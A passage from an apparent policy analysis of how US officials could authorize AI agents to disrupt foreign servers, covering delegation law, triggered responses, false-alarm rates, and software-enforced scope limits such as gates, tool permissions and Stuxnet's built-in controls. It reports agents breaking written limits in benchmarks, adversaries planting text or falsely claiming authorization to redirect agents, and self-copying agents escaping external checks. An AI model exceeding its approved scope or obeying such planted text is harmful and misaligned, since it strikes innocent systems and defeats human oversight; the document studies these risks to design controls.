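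The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, but its cyber exclusion may no longer apply. The department might have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both within the same 90 days, and either could contain rules for cyber agents. An official with access should get the current texts before relying on the exclusion.

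Members of Congress had tried to learn more beforehand. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from striking American troops (Gallego 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that he was still waiting for a reply about a week later. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that its drafters had meant it to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he also saw a chance for Congress to put human judgment into law.

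The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would do some of that. As NOTUS described it in June, the bill would forbid the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment," but didn't define those levels. Its effect on cyber operations would depend on the meaning of "attack." The department could cite Ney's view that few cyber operations amount to a use of force and argue that the rule doesn't cover most of them.

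### Tool or delegate

None of these texts settles whether an officer who lets an agent choose a target is using a weapon or delegating a decision. No US court appears to have ruled on this, and one is unlikely to soon, because most operations are secret and a foreign server's owner would have trouble bringing a case. In practice, executive branch lawyers decide the question unless Congress legislates.

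On one view, the agent is a tool. A commander who fires a homing missile at a group of ships decides whether to attack, what to attack and in which area. The missile's sensors then select a ship, and nobody describes this as delegating authority to the missile. Weapons with much more autonomy have existed for decades. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s.

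The Pentagon's public position is close to this view. A department official told NOTUS that the operator and their commanders, rather than the software, are responsible for whether the military uses an AI tool lawfully. The official also said that a human has always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which sets out an approval process for weapons that "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

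On the opposing view, the law gives the choice of target to particular people, and an officer who lets software make it has delegated authority without permission. The President may authorize the Secretary, and the Secretary may act through people and organizations in the department, but no statute mentions acting through a machine. A federal appeals court made a similar distinction for civilian agencies in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a case about telephone regulation. The court held that officials may generally delegate decisions to their subordinates but need clear permission from Congress to delegate them to outsiders, partly because it would otherwise be less clear who is accountable. If the Secretary couldn't let a contractor decide which foreign servers to destroy, it seems odd that the Secretary could buy the contractor's software and let it decide.

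The analogy is imperfect because the court was dealing with outside bodies that had their own interests, whereas a commander who launches an agent remains answerable for launching it. Courts also give presidents far more discretion in military affairs than they give telephone regulators.

*Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports one part of the delegation argument. They contend that the decision to strike increasingly happens in the software that assigns targets, so the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover that software as well as the drone or missile it directs. They don't claim that using such software is unlawful, and they want the United States to adopt more of it under the directive's controls.

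NSPM-11's definition of the chain of command supports both sides' arguments. If authority passes only through individuals, an AI agent can't hold any, and a person must always be the one using it. But if no individual decided to disable the clinic's server, it is fair to ask whose authority was behind the act.

The disagreement is over whether the agent applies an officer's decision or makes a new one. A homing missile's physical limits keep it close to the officer's decision, since it searches a small area for a few minutes for something that looks like a ship. An AI agent can run for months and reach computers in any country. It also identifies targets by reading what it finds and drawing conclusions, which is much closer to an intelligence analyst's work than to a missile sensor's.

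### An agent with five listed servers

Suppose the Secretary approves an agent to take five listed servers offline for three days. On either view, existing authority should be enough. People have picked the targets and the effect, and the lawyers can answer Ney's questions about each machine before launch. The agent chooses only its methods and timing. Under Directive 3000.09, it would be a semi-autonomous system because it engages only targets that an operator has selected, so it wouldn't need the senior reviews even if the department deleted the directive's cyber exclusion.

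The agent's route to the five machines could still raise an objection. If the agent is allowed to break into a sixth machine to reach them, it chooses that machine itself, and the sixth could be the American water utility that Anderson described. Approving entry to only those five avoids this objection but may put some of them out of reach.

Lists also go out of date. If the unit gave up a server and the hosting company rented it to a clinic the next day, an agent that went by the server's address would disable the clinic's system. That would be a serious but familiar kind of error. Commanders have bombed buildings after the enemy moved out, and lawyers treat this as a question of whether the commander took enough care to check. Such an error doesn't suggest that the commander gave away the decision.

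### An agent told to find a group's infrastructure

Suppose the approval is for the agent to find and disable the unit's infrastructure. A defender of the tool view would say that the Secretary has selected the enemy and the agent only recognizes the enemy's equipment. The directive partly supports this view because it allows a semi-autonomous weapon to engage "specific target groups" as well as individual targets. Its examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of vessels. Just Security notes that the repeated word "particular" suggests that a description like "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but the department hasn't explained how closely connected a group's members must be.

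The same article describes a drone swarm sent to strike a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. It is even harder to determine what an approval to attack a hacking unit's infrastructure covers, because the number of tanks was fixed, while the unit can rent new servers every day and share them with strangers.

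"Infrastructure" could also include the hosting company's network, the unit's email provider or the bank that handles its payments. Each would raise different legal and diplomatic problems, and the Secretary would have approved that one word without considering any of them. If the operation relied on section 1642 of the 2019 act, the agent would decide what was proportional and which machines were in foreign cyberspace.

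A 2019 law makes the gap more obvious. When the Secretary approves a concept of operations under authority delegated by the President, the Armed Services committees must receive a list of the countries where it may be used. An accurate list would require someone to decide beforehand where the agent may go. The Secretary could instead name every country where the unit might conceivably rent a server, but the committees would learn very little from that list.

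The delegation argument is stronger in this case. No public text forbids the operation, and the President could probably authorize it explicitly. But officials shouldn't stretch an approval written with named targets in mind to cover it, since the agent would be deciding the questions that are the reason the law requires approval. An official who wants such an operation should ask the President or the Secretary for written authority that expressly allows the agent to select machines.

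The wording of the description could change that assessment. "Any server outside the United States that is now sending commands to this malicious software" is much narrower than "the unit's infrastructure." It sets a factual test that an officer could have applied by hand, and it excludes the bank and the email provider. An agent applying that test works more like a missile's sensor. The agent could still disable a server that meets the test but that the unit shares with a clinic.

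## Choose what to approve in advance

An official who lets an AI agent choose which machines to disrupt has to approve the disruption before anyone knows which machines it will affect. How much the official can know when giving approval depends on whether it covers a single operation, a campaign, a class of operations or a response to a trigger.

### Four forms of approval

The examples in this table continue the case of the foreign unit inside American water utilities.

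| Form | Example | What the approver knows | What the approver gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operation | Take one named server offline for three days | The machine, the effect, the rough date and the likely collateral effects | Some choices of method |
| Campaign | Disrupt the unit's operations for six months | The adversary, the purpose and the overall level of risk | The choice of targets, and the chance to reconsider before each one |
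| Class of operations | Disable any foreign server that sends commands to this malicious software | The description a target must fit | The number of operations, and the judgment that each machine fits |
| Triggered response | If a foreign machine orders a utility's pumps to shut down, disable that machine for an hour | The trigger and the response | The decision to act on the day |

A triggered response, also called a pre-authorized response, can begin without anyone deciding to start it at that moment. The Secretary of Defense might sign one in March, and it might begin in October, during ceasefire talks with the country where the target server is located. In a campaign, a commander could wait until the talks ended.

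PPD-20, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* under President Obama, had a provision resembling each form. The President had to approve any operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences," such as deaths or serious economic harm. Commanders could conduct cyber operations as part of a military action the President had already approved. Agencies had to draft criteria for responding to persistent malicious activity, and the President would approve them as a set. In an emergency, the Secretary could act without waiting for the President.

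PPD-20's criteria and its emergency power both excluded operations likely to have significant consequences. Subordinates could plan less damage when the President would know less about an operation in advance. A drafter could sensibly copy that principle but can't cite PPD-20 as authority, because NSPM-13 replaced it in 2018. WorkScoop reported that a White House official later called the new framework much quicker, but the forms of approval it allows are secret.

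One delegation can also combine several forms of approval. For example, the Secretary could approve a six-month campaign, let an agent disable matching servers for up to a day, and require separate approval for each permanent deletion.

Approval by class has a long history in conventional war. Under US rules of engagement, once the appropriate authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members even if they have done nothing threatening. The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a guide for military lawyers, describes this as a shift in the basis for attack "from conduct to status." Soldiers can often recognize status from a uniform or a type of tank, but a server has nothing comparable, so an agent has to infer from the server's behavior that it belongs to the unit.

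### Self-defense under the standing rules

The most familiar pre-authorized response is self-defense. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy of its standing rules of engagement, which date from 2005 and were still current when the handbook came out. The Secretary of Defense approves these rules and so authorizes the response in advance. A unit commander who sees a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force, has both a right and an obligation to defend the unit.

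Under the rules, commanders should give a warning if time permits. They may use force only while the other side continues to commit hostile acts or show hostile intent. The response can be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope must not exceed what is required to stop the attack.

These rules are a poor model for a software trigger because they rely heavily on the commander's judgment. The sections on sea and air operations warn that no list of actions will define hostile intent in all cases, and a chart of warning signs for space operations comes with the caution that it isn't a checklist. A program that fires on a trigger has to either work from some kind of checklist or exercise the judgment that the rules reserve for a commander.

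Most hacking wouldn't meet the legal test for self-defense. Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual* notes that, under the department's 2015 manual, the incidents people loosely call cyber "attacks" aren't necessarily armed attacks that give a state the right of self-defense. A state has a much stronger claim to self-defense when a foreign unit shuts off a city's water than when it copies a utility's customer records, which is espionage. An approval that cites self-defense therefore needs a trigger based on the harm rather than on "unauthorized access", which would be far too broad.

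### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

President Eisenhower gave advance approval for a triggered nuclear response. A 1956 policy, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, left any advance authorization to use nuclear weapons to the President (quoted in Wellerstein 2020). Eisenhower signed a general authorization in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions to commanders in late 1959.

Eisenhower gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons to a few top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) lists the attacks that could trigger this authority, including a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles launched at it from a submarine, and a major assault on an area abroad that major US forces occupied.

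Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself because he didn't want commanders to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation." He also wanted the deputy secretary of defense to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way. The authority lasted only until a commander could communicate with the President or a successor.

Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government records, describe two more safeguards. If the Soviets attacked the continental United States or US forces abroad, a commander had to make every effort to reach the President before responding, as far as the survival of the command allowed. Eisenhower also didn't want commanders to pass the authority to lower-level officers without specific presidential approval.

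The commanders had the most freedom where there were the fewest bystanders. According to a 1964 summary for President Johnson, they could use nuclear weapons without consulting the President only against threatening military targets, such as incoming bombers, over the high seas or in the upper atmosphere. If Soviet forces attacked US troops overseas, commanders who couldn't reach the President could strike the attackers, but they could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

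Despite this care, the conditions for using nuclear weapons were broad. Burr points out that the instructions didn't distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces overseas. A commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons in response to a tank invasion.

Eisenhower gave this authority to senior officers, who would have to judge for themselves whether the trigger had occurred, so his instructions are weak support for letting software make that judgment. But the rule that the authority expires when communications return would suit the kind of agent the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE, which would work inside an isolated network. The agent could act alone while out of contact, but would have to stop and request approval once it could reach its commander.

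### Automatic defenses on ships

A missile flying just above the waves can leave a ship's crew a minute or less to react, so the US Navy lets some weapons fire automatically. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Aegis is a larger combat system that connects a ship's radar to its missiles. In automatic mode, it fires at objects that match criteria the crew has entered, such as speed and heading.

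Here the ship's captain approves firing in advance, within standing rules, at objects that move like an attacking weapon. The crew chooses when to turn on the automatic mode, watches it and can switch it off. Directive 3000.09 exempts such systems from senior review if they operate under human supervision, fire at objects rather than people, and defend a crewed ship or base against a sudden or overwhelming attack.

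Mistakes still happen. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles. Some of the rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri, which had released the chaff. The damage was minor, partly because the gun fires short bursts and reaches only a mile or so.

### Emergency cyber actions and MonsterMind

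PPD-20's "emergency cyber actions" are the closest published precedent in cyberspace. President Obama authorized the Secretary of Defense in advance to take them when an imminent threat or ongoing attack left no time to get the President's approval. Other agency heads with the appropriate authorities could also take them under the same conditions. The directive classed these actions as defensive because of their purpose, although they could disrupt machines on other people's networks.

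Before acting, the Secretary had to determine, among other things, that:

- the action was necessary to prevent imminent deaths or significant damage with lasting national impact;
- network defense or law enforcement would not be enough in the time available;
- the action was unlikely to have significant consequences;
- it would be nonlethal and no larger or longer than necessary.

The Secretary also had to consult other agencies when practicable and report to the President as soon as feasible. PPD-20 ordered agencies to prepare exercises and detailed concepts of operations. With good staff and rehearsals, a Secretary could perhaps make these determinations in a few minutes, but nobody could make them in two seconds. PPD-20 moved the emergency decision from the President to another senior person, the Secretary.

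In 2014, Snowden described an NSA program called MonsterMind to *Wired*. According to the Christian Science Monitor's summary of his account, *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would constantly look for traffic patterns that indicated a known or suspected foreign attack, and could fire back without human involvement.

Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." He also objected that the NSA would have to monitor virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad to spot the attacks.

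The evidence for the program is thin. The Monitor traces the description to *Wired*'s interviews with Snowden and notes that *Wired* described the program as "in the works," while SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* attributes the description to a leaked document. The NSA declined to comment on the specifics. Neither report covers who would have approved the automatic response, what safeguards it would have had or whether the NSA ever turned it on. MonsterMind therefore mainly serves to illustrate the problem with automatic counterattacks and does not prove that the United States has made any.

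### What changes in cyberspace

Automatic ship defenses work fairly well because the crew can see the threat, the danger is confined to a small area, and the engagement ends quickly.

A ship's Phalanx gun destroys an incoming missile that its radar detects, and the crew doesn't need to know who launched it. The equivalent in a computer network is blocking hostile traffic as it arrives, which a utility can do on its own equipment without any presidential delegation. Disabling the machine that sent the traffic is more like bombing the launch site, which Phalanx doesn't do. The Phalanx precedent therefore supports automatic defense much better than automatic counterattack.

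The machine sending an attack often belongs to someone innocent. In January 2024, the Justice Department announced that it had removed malicious software from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. Chinese state hackers had been using the routers to hide where their attacks on American infrastructure came from. An automatic response to that traffic could have disabled the internet connection of one of those homes or offices. PPD-20 required the President's approval for operations likely to have effects inside the United States, except in an emergency.

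One line in the standing rules of engagement hints that the military had considered this problem by 2005. The line, in the section on information operations, lists actions that adversely affect "intermediary and adversary systems temporarily and minimally." An intermediary system is presumably one that an attacker passes through. But the Department of Defense blacked out the surrounding text, so the line could describe something commanders may do or something they must ask permission to do.

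The area affected by a cyber operation is also harder to limit. A captain at sea can check which ships and aircraft are within a mile, but PPD-20 warned that even subtle cyber operations could have effects in places other than the intended target. Eisenhower gave commanders the most freedom over the high seas, where there were few civilians. Cyberspace has no equivalent area, because every server is in some country and belongs to someone, and many servers hold the data of unrelated people.

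Under military air defense rules, commanders have to consider whether an unidentified aircraft might be civilian, hijacked or in distress. When feasible, a pilot flies up to look at it. A similar check of a foreign server would mean breaking into it or asking its owner, and either would usually take too long for a machine-speed response.

The third difference is time. A missile attack ends within a minute or so, leaving the gun with no targets. An intruder may sit inside a water utility for months before doing any damage. That delay weakens the case for an automatic response, because an officer with months to act can spend an hour deciding. The case is stronger in the last stage, when the intruder starts sending commands to the pumps. A drafter should tie the trigger to that stage and have the response end soon after the commands do.

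### Ten attacks among 10,000 alerts

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it sets off a response. Suppose a monitoring system for water utilities raises 10,000 alerts a year, and 10 of them are real attacks by foreign states. A detector that catches 99 percent of the real attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other alerts would flag about 10 real attacks and 100 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but the pattern appears wherever real attacks are rare.

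On average, the detector flags 9.9 of the 10 real attacks. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,990 alerts, or 99.9. If every flag triggers a response, there are about 110 responses a year, and only about 9 percent of them (9.9 of 109.8) are justified.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that it makes mistakes on different alerts than the first. The table assumes that the second check also recognizes 99 percent of real attacks and that a response requires both checks to agree.

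| Arrangement | Justified responses a year | Unjustified responses a year | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Second check, fully independent, that passes 1% of the first detector's false alarms | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Second check that passes half of the first detector's false alarms | 9.8 | 50.0 | 16% |

The independent check would add very few missed attacks, raising the rate from about one every ten years to one every five. But independence is hard to achieve. If both checks rely on the address that traffic appears to come from, both will be wrong if that address is forged. It would be better for the second check to use different evidence, such as a sensor showing that the pumps have changed speed. Two copies of the same AI model, given the same data, would probably share many of their mistakes.

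An officer could be the second check. The detector raises about 110 alerts a year, roughly two a week, which is few enough for an officer to review. The only good reason to leave people out in this example is that some attacks would do their damage before an officer could answer the phone.

Limiting the response to reversible actions leaves the justified share at 9 percent but makes each mistake less harmful. With one detector, there are about ten wrong responses for every right one, so the policy is worthwhile only if stopping a real attack does at least ten times as much good as a wrong response does harm. If the response wipes a server, about 100 machines a year lose their data for no reason. If it blocks a server for an hour, the mistakes cause about 100 hours of outages a year, spread across 100 owners, which could well be worth it to prevent ten attacks on water supplies.

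The standing rules already take this approach in space, where "localized, reversible, temporary effects" are the preferred way to counter a threat. But a reversible effect on a machine can permanently harm the people who depend on it. Losing records for an hour might only inconvenience a clinic, but it might be disastrous for an emergency room.

The tool's effects also have to be reversible when it fails. Snowden told *Wired* that in 2012 the NSA tried to hack into a major internet router in Syria and accidentally made it unusable, temporarily crippling the country's internet access. If that account is right, an attempt to gain covert access did more damage than many deliberate attacks.

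The calculation is too optimistic in two ways. It counts a response as justified if the attack was real, even if the response hits the wrong machine. If half of the real attacks came through hijacked machines, fewer than 5 percent of the single detector's responses would reach the attacker's own equipment, and only about 45 percent would with the independent check. The calculation also treats false alarms as accidents, but an adversary who learned what the detector looks for could cause them on purpose and choose whose machines they pointed to.

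### Whether to approve triggered responses

The best argument for approving a response in advance is that officials can think more carefully before an attack than during one. They have months to consult lawyers, ask the State Department about particular countries and test how a block affects a shared server, while an officer in the middle of an attack has no time for any of this. Having humans in the loop did not stop the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew had a few minutes to decide whether the approaching aircraft was hostile, and they misread their own data.

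An opinion article in The Cipher Brief similarly argues that reviewers who can't check an AI system's reasoning in the time available are only signing off on its decisions. Human review then adds delay without adding safety. The article argues for treating reversible actions differently from irreversible ones, and contained effects differently from uncontained ones. It also places more responsibility on the people who decided what the system may do. An official who approved a bad trigger would then have to answer for it and couldn't blame the officer on duty.

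*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives an example in which delay is plainly harmful. Software defending an electricity grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to keep the failure from spreading, so people would exercise their authority beforehand, through the limits they design into the system. The argument is convincing for a grid operator's own network, though even there, current practice would keep the software from changing safety-critical controls without a person's permission. Disabling someone else's server in another country is a much bigger step than isolating one's own substation.

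The first argument against approving triggered responses in advance is that the commander doesn't choose the target and the day, as they would in a planned operation. The other side's behavior determines both, and a third party who can imitate that behavior can determine them too. In Snowden's example, someone in China could get the United States to attack a Russian hospital. Better detectors make this harder, but an adversary can keep testing them until something works.

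A faulty trigger can also disable fifty wrong servers before anyone notices, whereas an officer who disables one will probably hear about it before disabling another. If two countries both have automatic responses, each may treat the other's response as a new attack. Triggered responses remove the chance to pause before the first action. Just Security's article on autonomous agents says serious escalation in cyberspace is rare partly because of human operators and states' ability to pause, redirect or abort operations.

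Secrecy makes errors in advance approvals harder to correct. President Johnson denied during the 1964 election campaign that commanders had any advance authority to use nuclear weapons, although he had approved instructions giving them that authority in March. The public didn't learn about the instructions until the 1980s. A badly written trigger for a cyber operation could go uncorrected for just as long if Congress and outside experts never see it.

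The case against advance approval is much stronger for lasting damage to machines abroad. The approver can't know whose machine the response will hit, and nobody can undo the damage afterward. The case for advance approval holds in narrower circumstances, when an attack would do serious harm within seconds, two different kinds of evidence confirm it, and blocking the traffic at home wouldn't be enough. Even then, a temporary response is enough. Software could disable the sending machine for an hour while an officer finds out who owns it and decides whether to do more. If the officer does nothing, the machine should come back on automatically.

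## Write limits that software can enforce

A one-hour limit on a response works only if something stops the response when the hour is up, and the other limits in an approval need enforcement too. The Secretary can sign a document that confines an agent to one country, but the agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone compares them with the document. Drafters should therefore express as much of the approved scope as possible in coded limits that software can check before each action.

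Most published work on such limits comes from penetration testing, in which companies pay security firms to try to break into their systems. A firm that uses an AI agent has permission to attack the client's machines and may commit a crime if the agent accesses anyone else's. Setting limits is easier for the firm than for the military because the client knows which systems it owns and wants the firm to know too.

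### Turn the scope into conditions

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, start with a typical client's letter. It lets an agent examine any address under the client's domain name, read pages but not submit anything, make up to 10,000 requests and report only to one dashboard. The researchers turn the letter into five tests for every action the agent proposes:

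- Is the target in scope?
- Is this kind of action allowed?
- Is it free of any specific ban? (A ban overrides a permission.)
- Does it fit within the remaining budget?
- If it sends out information, may the information go there?

A monitoring program blocks any action that fails a test. For example, if a page in scope redirects the agent to another company's site, the agent may load the page but not follow the redirect.

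An offensive operation needs more conditions than these, and some are much harder to check than others. Targets are easy to check if the scope lists numerical internet addresses. Domain names are riskier because a hacking group owns its names and can point them to other machines at any time. David and colleagues have software translate each name into an address beforehand and keep that address for a set period. If the period is long, the agent might attack a machine that the group has given up, but if it is short, the group might redirect the agent to a hospital by changing where the name points.

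Software can't observe who rents a server, but it can check whether an intelligence officer has confirmed the renter's identity in the past day, so the limit should require that confirmation. Location is easier to check because commercial databases match IP addresses to countries, but they contain errors. A cautious scope would require two databases to agree on the country and treat an address as out of bounds if they disagree.

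The drafter can rank the possible effects by severity, perhaps from slowing a service, to stopping it, to deleting files, and specify the most severe one allowed. This limits what the agent does to the server but not what happens to the people who rely on it.

If spread is capped at *B* machines, the agent may enter another only if fewer than *B* have been entered so far. The count has to cover every copy of the agent, because ten copies that may each enter three machines can enter 30 in total.

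An expiry time lets the monitoring program refuse every action after the deadline. But a server the agent disabled one minute before the deadline could stay down for good, so the scope needs a second timer to end the effects of earlier actions.

The list of systems to avoid should override every permission. But it protects only the systems that someone thought to include.

Finally, some events should return the decision to a person. Under the White House's August 2026 cybercrime memorandum, a company that unintentionally targets a system in the United States must stop and notify the government. Uncertainty can also be a reason to return the decision to a person. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a client that excludes an address called "staging" from a test. The agent then finds one called "internal-staging." If a separate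 model estimates a 55 percent probability that this address is in scope, a person decides.

The scope must also specify what the agent does while it waits for authorization. In a 2026 commentary for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that the system should hold for a limited time before any high-stakes action, then abort if nobody has authorized it. An operator would see four outcomes: act, hand over to a human, hold or abort. Aborting by default will lose some opportunities, but it prevents the system from treating a busy officer's silence as consent.

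### Instructions, tools and gates

A drafter can put a limit in the agent's instructions, in the permissions of its tools, or in a separate gate that its traffic must pass through.

Instructions are the easiest option, and they can express almost anything. *ATOBench* (2026), a test of security agents, includes rules that confine the agent to one web address and the pages under it, forbid destructive actions, and require it to treat whatever it reads on the target as evidence and never as orders. But the agent's own model interprets such rules. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models kept to written limits in 34.4 to 86.7 percent of runs on tasks they could complete only by breaking those limits.

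An adversary can also trick a model into exceeding its limits. In the campaign that Anthropic reported, the attackers got Claude to cooperate by falsely telling it that the work was authorized and defensive. An American AI agent would continually read text on enemy machines, and an adversary could plant text there to make it act as if its orders had changed.

Tool permissions limit an agent without having to persuade it to comply. If the agent's only tool can stop a website and restart it, the agent can't delete files, however badly it misreads the situation. It could still stop the wrong website, unless the tool works on only one. This protection largely disappears if the agent also has a general-purpose tool, such as a command line with full control of the server.

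A gate is a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), an instruction only makes a model less likely to propose an action outside the scope, while an outside check filters which actions take effect.

David and colleagues proved that such a gate works whatever assumptions the model acts on. The agent has broken no limit before it acts. Each time it proposes an action, the gate allows the action only if it passes all five tests, given everything the agent has done so far. Blocking an action changes nothing. The record of completed actions therefore stays within the limits, however many actions the agent proposes. The researchers checked the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning, but left out time limits.

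| Where the limit is | What applies it | If the model misjudges its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model | The limit can fail, because the same model decides whether it applies |
| Tool permissions | The tool | The agent can't cause effects that its tools can't produce, but it may use a permitted tool on the wrong machine |
| Separate gate | Software outside the model | The limit holds for anything the gate can observe for itself |

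A gate also survives the model swaps that Cyber Command plans, whereas operators would have to test written instructions again with each new model.

The proof assumes that every action passes through a working gate, that the gate identifies each action correctly and that someone wrote the right limits. All of these assumptions are harder to meet in an offensive operation. A gate that receives only encrypted traffic can check a message's destination but not the request inside it. David and colleagues would put the gate where it can read requests before encryption, but even there they guarantee nothing about harmful content inside an allowed request. Gates are therefore better at controlling which machines an agent reaches than what it does to them, so the tools should enforce the cap on severity.

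A gate can also repeat the agent's mistakes. Suppose the scope covers any server that sends commands to the malicious software in the water utilities. The gate can check targets independently if data from sensors at the utilities identifies those servers. But if it relies on the agent for this information, it will approve any server the agent wrongly includes.

The Modern War Institute commentary points out that harm can build up from steps that each look innocent. A gate that checks steps one at a time will miss it. A budget helps because it counts across steps, but it can't recognize a pattern. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of checks on security agents, found that a fixed policy wasn't enough to enforce scope and that the checker also needed to see the request behind an action. A checker that can use that context is usually another AI model, which can also make mistakes.

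The assumption that all traffic passes through the gate is the hardest to meet. It is realistic while the agent runs on Cyber Command's computers and connects to foreign machines from there. It fails if the agent copies itself onto those machines, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do inside isolated networks. Any limits must then be copied along with the agent.

### Stuxnet's built-in limits

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-documented weapon with limits built into it. It sabotaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. Its makers could not rely on reaching it over the internet once it was inside the plant, so they built everything it needed into the worm.

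Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, which the security company updated in February 2011, describes limits that correspond to several parts of an approved scope:

- **Target:** The working sabotage code acted only on one type of Siemens industrial controller, and only if the controller's network had at least 33 devices for setting motor speed from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. It then monitored those devices until they were in a particular state of operation.
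- **Spread:** The worm deleted itself from a USB drive after the drive had infected three computers. It also copied itself to a drive only if the infection was less than 21 days old.
- **Expiry:** It would not infect a computer after June 24, 2012.
- **Systems to avoid:** It shut itself down on any computer with a certain value in its settings, which Symantec thought could be a "do not infect" marker.

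By September 29, 2010, Stuxnet had nevertheless infected about 100,000 computers in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent of the computers were in Iran. The true number of infections was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that contacted the worm's control servers.

The target check apparently worked, since nobody seems to have reported that Stuxnet sabotaged another plant. But tens of thousands of owners outside Iran had to remove a foreign government's software from their computers. Symantec said these infections were likely "collateral damage" and suggested that the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach a plant with no internet connection.

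The cap on spread was weak because it applied to each drive and not to the worm as a whole. Suppose every infected computer passes Stuxnet to one new drive. The original drive infects 3 computers, their drives infect 9 more, then 27, and after ten rounds the total is 88,572, even though no drive has exceeded its limit of three. Stuxnet also spread across local networks, where the limit didn't apply. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organizations. It thought the cap had helped slow the worm, but that gaps in its own data explained more of the pattern.

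The stop date came almost 21 months after Symantec's count, too late to prevent any of this. One of the worm's methods of spreading across networks had its own cutoff, January 1, 2030, though the general stop date would have taken effect first. A drafter who allows several dates in one system should at least check that they agree.

The makers also loosened their limits over time. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an older version, in circulation by November 2007, that spread only through infected project files for Siemens' programming software. It was due to stop spreading on July 4, 2009, but Symantec dates the first of the more aggressive versions to June 22, twelve days earlier. An expiry date in the code therefore constrains only one version of a weapon. The approval must expire too, so that nobody can release a successor without a new decision.

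Stuxnet at least followed fixed rules, but an agent that rewrites its own copies, as ECHOTRIBBLE would, might drop a limit or change it by mistake. The limits would have to be in a part of the software that the agent can't edit, with one budget for all copies. Copies that can't communicate can't share a running total, so each would need a fixed share of the budget before it is released. An agent with a budget of 12 machines could give four copies three machines each, and every machine a copy enters and every further copy it makes would count against its share.

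### Legal terms that resist encoding

Stuxnet's makers could describe their target by counting devices, but the law often depends on terms that software can't measure. Yazdinejad and colleagues want designers to translate principles such as proportionality into enforceable rules. Designers can do this for some of a principle's consequences, but applying the principle itself usually requires judgment. A drafter can replace such a term with a cautious proxy, reserve the question for a person, or exclude the operations in which the question arises.

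The law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can count the customers who lose service, but there is no common unit for comparing their losses with the advantage of disabling an enemy server, and that advantage may change from day to day. Software could instead enforce a cautious proxy, which might allow a 12-hour outage on a server with no other customers. The time limit should be low enough that lawyers would almost always accept the operations it allows, even though the agent must then forgo some lawful ones.

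"Use of force" is also hard for software to apply. International law has no agreed numerical threshold for when a cyber operation becomes a use of force, so lawyers consider how severe, immediate and direct its effects would be. The White House's cybercrime memorandum uses the term in one of its limits on what officials can approve. It makes more sense for a delegation to an AI agent to exclude every system that controls physical equipment, such as a power station or a hospital's machines. Few of the remaining operations would come near the threshold, and a proposal to attack a power station would go to the President or the Secretary separately.

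Intelligence officers must judge whether a foreign government controls a hacking group, and even they may be unsure. A government might direct a group, hire it for some jobs or merely tolerate it. Under the memorandum, officials presume that a group is not government-run unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Software could easily apply that presumption, but it would then treat a lack of intelligence as permission to act. It would be safer for the agent to act only against groups that an officer has cleared, and to stop if it finds signs of a government connection.

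How often a question comes up is a good guide to the choice. An officer can decide once whether a government controls a group, and the decision may hold for weeks. An agent may face questions of proportionality on every machine, and it would lose most of its speed if it waited for a person each time, so a proxy is more useful there. Exclusion suits operations that are rare and could do grave harm.

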